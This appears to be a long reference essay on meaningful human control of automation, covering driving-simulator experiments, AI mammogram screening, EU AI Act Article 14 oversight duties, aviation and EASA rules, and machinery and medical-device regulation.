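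The study found that meaningful human control was higher with the less autonomous robot. Verhagen's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, confirms that the study applied the earlier evaluation method. That method scores human involvement positively, so it may rate a robot higher for leaving more to the person, even if this doesn't improve the decisions.

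People who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions, especially in more morally sensitive situations. This suggests that a display can influence how people act on their responsibility, as well as how they feel about it. It doesn't establish that they were right to do so.

### Drivers and silent failures

The most detailed test built on the framework is a driving experiment by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They derived questions for drivers and predictions about the drivers' behaviour from three of the four properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They left out the fourth, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in every condition.

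Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. Their simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way country road and had to overtake slower vehicles. Each driver completed one drive by hand and eight with automated steering. On every automated drive, the car failed to allow for a motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path without warning, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

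On half of the automated drives, the driver and the car shared control, both applying force to the wheel at the same time. On the other half, they traded control. The automation disengaged if the driver turned the wheel hard enough, and took over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. After each automated drive, the driver rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

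Drivers under shared control reacted faster to the failures. They also used less force and kept a greater safety margin from the motorcyclist, measured as the time left before a collision. In exploratory comparisons, they felt more in control, understood the car better and felt more as if they were working with it.

The difference in reaction times was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but part of it may come from how the researchers detected a reaction. They looked for the moment when driver and car began to push against each other under shared control, and for a change in who had authority over the steering under traded control. The safety margin, which doesn't depend on this definition, improved less, by 0.35 standard deviations.

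### Only one predicted link

George and colleagues had also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive. If these links were reliable, a car could estimate from a driver's steering whether the driver felt in control.

The data confirmed only one of them. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. The statistical evidence for this link was quite strong (*p* = 0.001). But the car was following a pre-recorded path, so it never understood anyone's intentions. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and infer that designers can make people feel understood just by tuning the steering. The result is therefore a reason not to use drivers' impressions to measure tracking.

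Another link was significant, but in the opposite direction from what was expected. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control (*p* = 0.014). With 15 tests, a result this strong could easily appear by chance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

If the link is real, feeling in control may have made drivers complacent. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. But their analysis adjusted for the type of control, so shared control could have improved both even if, under either type, the drivers who felt most in control reacted latest. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make the driver feel more in control afterwards. They propose that future studies look at intentional binding, although the doubts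 about what it measures would apply here too.

Drivers gave high ratings for responsibility under both types of control. The researchers had told them that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene, so this instruction may partly explain the ratings. The ratings don't show that it would be fair to blame a driver who failed to save the motorcyclist.

Most of the predicted links may have failed to appear because 24 drivers were too few, or because one rating for a whole drive cannot capture an event that lasts a few seconds. The drivers also knew to expect trouble and experienced a failure on every automated drive. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about automated cars.

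### The same test for an autopilot, a suturing robot and a diagnostic aid

George and colleagues turn their procedure into six steps for designing similar experiments:

1. Find a situation in which the person's reasons and the machine's behaviour may conflict, because of different beliefs, desires or intentions.
2. Decide which of the four properties matter in that situation.
3. Use those properties to choose what to ask people about their experience.
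4. Choose objective measures of behaviour, and predict how each will relate to the answers.
5. Run the experiment and analyse the results.
6. If necessary, revise the questions and measures in light of what participants say afterwards.

They suggest that the approach could extend to operators of other automated systems. For the three machines that opened this reference, the first four steps might look like this:

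| Step | Autopilot | Suturing robot | Diagnostic aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The automatic throttle silently stops holding the speed during an approach | Tissue moves after the surgeon has approved the plan, so the next stitch would miss the edge | The program leaves a visible cancer unmarked, and marks a harmless shadow on another image |
| Main properties | Compatible representations; enough ability to recover | Compatible representations; ability and authority to stop the robot | Compatible representations; ability and authority to disagree |
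| Question for the person | "Did you know what was controlling the speed?" | "Could you tell where the next stitch would go?" | "Did you know what an unmarked image meant?" |
| Behaviour to record | Time until a pilot notices; lowest speed reached | Whether the surgeon stops the robot before the stitch; number of unnecessary stops | Opinion before and after seeing the program's result; final decision |

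An airline could run the autopilot test in a full simulator, and a hospital could use artificial tissue for the robot and old mammograms with known outcomes for the program. Most trials should contain no failure, so that people can't do well just by intervening every time. Experimenters would also have to define a reaction the same way for every design they compare.

The diagnostic aid needs the biggest change to the method. A driver's hands on the wheel give a continuous record of disagreement, but a radiologist's disagreement may go unrecorded unless they give an opinion before seeing the program's result. The conflict should also come from a real weakness in the program. If experimenters delete a correct mark, they can learn how the radiologist responds, but not whether the radiologist understands when the program tends to fail.

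For the surgeon, a fair test would include a failure that nobody could stop in time. A surgeon who still reported feeling fully in control would be overestimating their abilities. The hospital would then have grounds to change the robot or the surgeon's responsibility, no matter how well the surgeon did on the other trials.

### How much of tracking and tracing these measures capture

| Measure | Tracking | Tracing |
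|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer's share | Nothing about whether the action was right | Whether the person on watch affects the outcome, but not what they understand |
| Triage interviews | Whether professionals thought the decisions fitted their values | Whether they felt responsible |
| Firefighting method | Whether decisions follow ethical guidelines | The operator's awareness, understanding and ability to intervene |
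| Driving experiment | Whether driver and car together avoided the motorcyclist | Whether the driver felt responsible |

The firefighting method reveals the most about tracing because it tests what operators know instead of just asking how they feel. The driving experiment provides the best behavioural evidence about tracking, but it tests only one obvious reason, the need to avoid a collision. In a hospital, people may disagree about which reasons the machine should respond to. An experimenter can check whether a program follows a screening guideline, but this won't settle whether the guideline accepts too many false alarms.

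All four measures focus on the person at the controls. None assesses whether an engineer understood the machine, whether a manager allowed enough time for checking, or whether either of them accepts being accountable. A patient's family would need to be able to trace an outcome back to a responsible person. George and colleagues point out that their question about responsibility doesn't cover this, only a person's awareness at the time.

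A hospital could test whether control of a program is meaningful by auditing a random sample of its past decisions, including ones that caused no harm. It would ask staff and the manufacturer to identify who had set the relevant threshold, who knew the program's limits and who had agreed to answer for it. If nobody could do this within a few days for an ordinary case, they probably couldn't do it after a death.

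Tracking also needs a more direct test, which could draw on Nozick's theory of knowledge. Engineers would change a fact that ought to matter, for instance by adding a realistic tumour to a healthy image, and check whether the program and the radiologist together changed their decision. They would then change something that ought *not* to matter, such as traces of a particular X-ray machine, and check whether the decision stayed the same. Unlike measures of a person's share of the outcome or their feeling of control, this test could reveal a system that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons.

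## What rules and standards in each sector require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the providers (usually the makers) of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many of those used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. The rule shows what regulators already expect of human overseers and where meaningful human control would require more, but it doesn't prove that anyone can meet those expectations.

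### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. An inspector would find some of them much easier to check than others:

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | How an inspector might check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Question them, or plant faults and see what they notice |
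| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Read the training records, which prove little |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Ask what particular outputs mean |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Give them wrong outputs and count how many they reject |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Press the stop button |

Clause (a) covers the technical half of the tracing condition. The list omits the other half, which is that overseers understand that others may fairly hold them to account. Clause (b) calls for awareness of automation bias, but teaching students in Skitka's study about this bias did not help them notice events that the machine failed to flag.

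A system can also satisfy clause (d) while giving people hardly any choice, as it did for the drone supervisors who could only accept or reject a single action. Clause (e) suits the suturing robot, which can stop between stitches. It is harder to apply to an aircraft in the air, which has no safe state to halt in, or to the mammogram program, which has finished its work before the radiologist sees the mark. The article allows for such differences by requiring only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

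Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital would have to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal and economic analysis of these duties, points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but not to be present. This is consistent with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that presence guarantees very little, but it makes oversight depend heavily on whether that person can actually override the system.

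Xu and colleagues distinguish between control, oversight and final authority. Control is the ability to intervene on a particular output, oversight is the wider set of arrangements by which people govern a system, and final authority is formal responsibility for the decision. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act deal with control and oversight. National law mostly settles who has final authority, so a hospital could comply with the Act and still leave its radiologists to take all the blame.

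The AI Act is stricter about identifying people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. European breast screening also usually has two readers, but the Act does not require a second reader for medical systems.

### When the duties apply

No hospital has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

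A mammogram program on the market before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Medical AI companies update their products often, so whether a product stays exempt will often depend on which updates count as significant.

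The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Companies and hospitals previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This makes compliance easier for small firms, but the tracing condition requires somebody who understands the system, and training that staff did not understand would not produce such a person.

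The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where the AI Act's requirements, including the human oversight duty in Article 14, can be limited because a product's own safety law already gives equal protection. So it is not yet certain how much of that duty will apply to medical devices.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the duties apply, only contracts can settle whether a human can really act as the fallback. This overstates the legal gap a little. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, but national rules on negligence and product liability still apply, as Xu and colleagues note. A hospital that buys a program now can ask the maker to show, as a condition of the sale, that radiologists can catch the program's errors.

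### The difficulty of testing compliance

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers miss most of the system's errors. An auditor could instead watch overseers work with a system that sometimes fails, and measure whether they notice the failures and respond correctly.

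Langer and colleagues worry that such tests need expert staff, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and might have to be repeated whenever the software or the staff change. They suggest combining tests with checklists, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. This seems to put too much trust in checklists, which usually give a clear answer but don't show whether the oversight works.

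Testing whether a radiologist catches the mammogram program's errors may take less time than it sounds. A hospital that wants evidence of a catch rate of at least 80% could show the radiologist 600 old mammograms with known outcomes, including 30 that the program got wrong. At half a minute each, about what radiologists in the German PRAIM study spent on examinations without a label, this takes five hours. If the radiologist catches 27 of the 30 errors, the estimated rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%, so the hospital still can't be sure that the radiologist meets the target.

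Testing ten radiologists would take 50 hours and give a much firmer answer about the arrangement as a whole, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Fifty hours is reasonable for a program that will analyse tens of thousands of examinations a year. However, the radiologists would know they were being tested, and a comparable exercise for pilots or surgeons would cost far more per failure.

Somebody also has to choose the 80% figure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) criticises the AI Act for not defining "effective" oversight. Standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements, but a provider that follows them gains only a presumption of compliance, and a court could still find the oversight ineffective. Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

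### Aviation

Aviation law puts one person in charge of each flight. Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. International rules also give the pilot in command final authority. In an emergency, US rules let the pilot break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires.

This rule ties authority to responsibility more firmly than the AI Act does. By the standard of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, it gets authority and responsibility right but does not supply ability. The captain of the Lion Air flight, for example, had full legal authority over an aircraft whose software he had never heard of.

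US regulators required changes to MCAS before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. The software now compares both angle sensors, acts only once each time they indicate too steep an angle, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots had to train for it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and to explain how it can fail.

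The second sensor improved tracking, and the training and disclosure improved tracing. This is probably the clearest example in the three sectors of a rule that matches the framework, although the framework was not needed to write it. Disclosure to a regulator improves tracing less than the simulator training does, because it does not inform the crew.

**Levels of AI.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation. EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person's decisions. At Level 2, it acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention as events unfold. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training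 press, people can override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

By analogy, the mammogram program would be at Level 1 and the suturing robot at Level 2. A conventional autopilot resembles Level 2 in how it divides the work, but engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it falls under ordinary certification. Like the old ten-step scale of automation, these levels assign a single number to a whole system. They show how much authority the system has, but not whether its human supervisor has enough time or information.

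EASA published its first proposal for binding requirements for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It aims to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation, where the Act applies through aviation law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the requirements to each part of the sector. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

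Several of EASA's ideas are similar to the framework's. EASA wants applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and state what it should not be used for, which together make up most of a moral operational design domain. It accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person could realistically perform the expected role when things go wrong. EASA told Halldale that it would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service, a rule that would remove one cause of responsibility gaps.

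One of EASA's principles is more doubtful. It suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Suppose a program marks cracks in photographs of engine blades and a mechanic confirms each result. If the mechanic sees the marks first, the check is not very independent, because the marks can sway the mechanic as wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists. Regulators could count a check as independent only if the checker had formed an opinion before seeing the tool's output or had caught planted errors in a test.

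The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority". Pilots know the work, but they also have jobs to protect. Meaningful human control does not require sole human authority. It allows a machine to act first when a person would be too slow, as collision-avoidance systems on airliners already do in effect. If pilots had sole authority over something that happens in two seconds, they would be too slow to use it, and the main effect would be to make them easier to blame.

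EASA has nonetheless begun to consider Level 3 systems, where the person may be remote or not present at all. In June 2026, it put out for comment a draft paper that would extend its guidance, which is not law, to these systems. With such systems, tracing responsibility for outcomes would depend almost entirely on designers, airlines and the people who approve the system.

**Flying with fewer pilots.** European rules require two pilots for commercial flights on any jet and on aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, though one of them may take a short rest in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as current practice. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on earlier research, interviews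 with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

They found no adequate replacement for several things a second pilot does. In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The available sensors were worse than a person at detecting this, especially when the signs were subtle. A pilot can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

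Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety could not be demonstrated in some situations. A related conclusion covered aircraft flown by a single pilot throughout the flight. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* adds that cockpits would first need, among other things, systems to manage the pilot's workload and monitor their health.

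This does not prove that flying with fewer pilots is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, and the experiment on sleepiness found no effect on performance, though it had few participants. EASA kept the second pilot because nobody could show that removing one was safe. It did not require pilots to show that a second person was needed. Researchers took on a similar burden of proof when they tested AI in Swedish breast screening in the randomised MASAI trial, but many hospitals introduce AI without comparable testing.

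On ordinary long flights with relief pilots, crew members hand over to one another in mid-air. Rutten and colleagues also found that European rules contain nothing specific about the briefing for this handover. For a short rest in the cockpit, the guidance calls for an adequate briefing but doesn't specify its content. Air France flight 447 lost its autopilot soon after such a handover. The framework would recommend that the briefing cover at least which automatic modes are active, which readings are in doubt, and who will fly if the autopilot disconnects, so that the crew's understanding of the aircraft stays compatible with what it is doing.

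### Factory robots and surgical robots

The rules for a robot depend on its use. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, does not cover surgical robots, which are medical devices.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 sets out safety functions in more detail and brings in earlier guidance for people who work next to robots. It also treats collaboration as a feature of a particular use, not of the robot. The same arm might be safe beside a worker when it carries foam and unsafe when it holds a blade, so the company that installs it has to assess the whole task. This approach resembles a moral operational design domain. But the standard is mostly about preventing injury, and it wouldn't help people who check a robot's work, like those in Cymek's experiment, notice what the robot missed.

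The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace an older directive, comes closer to meaningful human control. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe state, but only while they can see the area where it is working, directly or through cameras. This fits well with the idea that ability and authority should go together, because supervisors have authority over the machine only when they have some of the information needed to exercise it.

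AI in machinery was also going to fall directly under the AI Act, but the July 2026 changes took it out. According to an explanatory memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the requirements for high-risk AI will now appear in the Machinery Regulation itself. The Commission has to add them through further legislation that applies by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under that regulation, so manufacturers may rely on those developed for the AI Act in the meantime.

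The move to the new machinery rules could drop the requirement that deployers assign competent people with enough authority to oversee AI. That requirement is in Article 26 of the AI Act, but the European Union's list of provisions that the machinery rules must reflect includes only Article 14, on design, and not Article 26. Employers have general duties to train workers and keep them safe, but these duties barely cover supervising AI. A factory could therefore buy a robot that one attentive person can oversee and have that person watch 20 of them.

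The Commission could reduce this risk without regulating employers by requiring each manufacturer to state how many machines one person can supervise and how long that person has to react to a failure. The manufacturer would have to support both figures with tests on ordinary workers. An employer who ignored the limit would then find it hard to blame the supervisor.

The five-level scale of autonomy for surgical robots describes what the robots can do but creates no legal duties. Under the framework, the scale would help determine when extra evidence is needed. If a robot carries out part of an operation from a plan the surgeon approved, its maker should have to show that surgeons can notice when the plan no longer fits the tissue and can finish by hand from whatever point the robot has reached.

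### Healthcare

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. This is similar to the tracing condition, because it requires that the clinician making the decision can understand the advice.

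The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a mammogram program still needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. For other kinds of advice, the condition is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the reasons will do so. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke and colleagues of cases in which AI agrees with a clinician's wrong first opinion. Clinicians tended to accept the agreement uncritically, which led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not help much, which fits what Spitzer and colleagues found about wrong advice. A program may therefore go unregulated because of a safeguard that clinicians seldom use.

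European device law has no such exemption for advice about individual patients. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, an independent body must usually assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The maker must define the program's intended purpose, reduce the risk of mistakes in using it, warn about remaining risks and monitor it after sale. These duties cover much of the maker's side of tracing, but they do not ensure that a hospital gives its radiologists enough time to disagree with the program.

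Both systems also focus on products presented as medical. Xu and colleagues describe how general-purpose AI can come to guide treatment as working habits gradually change, without certification and without anyone deciding to use it that way. This makes responsibility harder to trace than it is after an unsuitable purchase, because someone decided to make the purchase.

American states differ on whether AI may make the final decision about care. A California law in force since 2025 allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing treatment, but only a licensed clinician may refuse or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. In 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Utah, in contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system renews certain routine prescriptions by itself, under an agreement that waives some state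 rules.

California and Illinois require a clinician's decision, but this does not ensure that the clinician has time to make one. An insurer could comply by having a doctor approve the software's refusals all day. Utah's trial removes the doctor from each renewal, but it could still satisfy the tracing condition if officials and the company understand how the system fails, limit it to suitable drugs, check its decisions and accept responsibility for them. It is also much easier to define a safe domain for renewing familiar prescriptions than for deciding whether someone needs an operation.

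The information that comes with a program generally includes how accurate it is, and sometimes how accurate radiologists are when they use it. For the mammogram program, the framework would recommend requiring the maker to also report what share of the program's misses and false alarms radiologists caught in testing. If they caught only 30% of the misses, a hospital would know not to rely on radiologists to catch them, and a court would have some idea of how much to expect from a radiologist being sued.

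### Whether aviation needs the framework

Aviation arguably already does most of this, although its engineers and regulators developed their practices without the phrase "meaningful human control". Manufacturers document what an autopilot can and can't do, pilots rehearse failures in simulators, two people check each other, and independent agencies investigate accidents. Since 2014, EU law on incident reporting has also promoted a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, although gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable.

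The 737 MAX passed through this system, but it isn't clear that the framework would have stopped it. If a regulator had asked who in the cockpit would understand a failure of MCAS, Boeing could have answered that pilots already had a procedure for unwanted nose-down commands and would follow it. Boeing had assumed roughly that, and it was wrong. The question about tracing would have helped only if someone had then tested the answer on ordinary pilots who did not expect the failure, and aviation's own experts on human performance could have proposed that test.

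The framework is more useful on responsibility. Under existing rules, the pilot in command is responsible even if the pilot lacked the information or time to act, and the just culture principles that guide airlines do not bind criminal courts. Existing practices also do not guarantee that pilots keep the skills their role requires. An authority that holds pilots responsible for taking over from automation should at least know how often they fly by hand, but in 2016 the FAA could not readily determine this.

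The view is largely right about conventional autopilots, where the framework mostly renames good practice. It is less convincing for systems that learn from data, because a pilot can't learn their limits from a list of engineers' rules, and EASA is still working out what should replace that list. It also doesn't justify complacency in hospitals, where a radiologist rarely has a simulator, a second person whose job is to check, or an independent agency that will investigate a missed cancer without looking for someone to blame. These would improve human control of the mammogram program more than a policy that promises such control.
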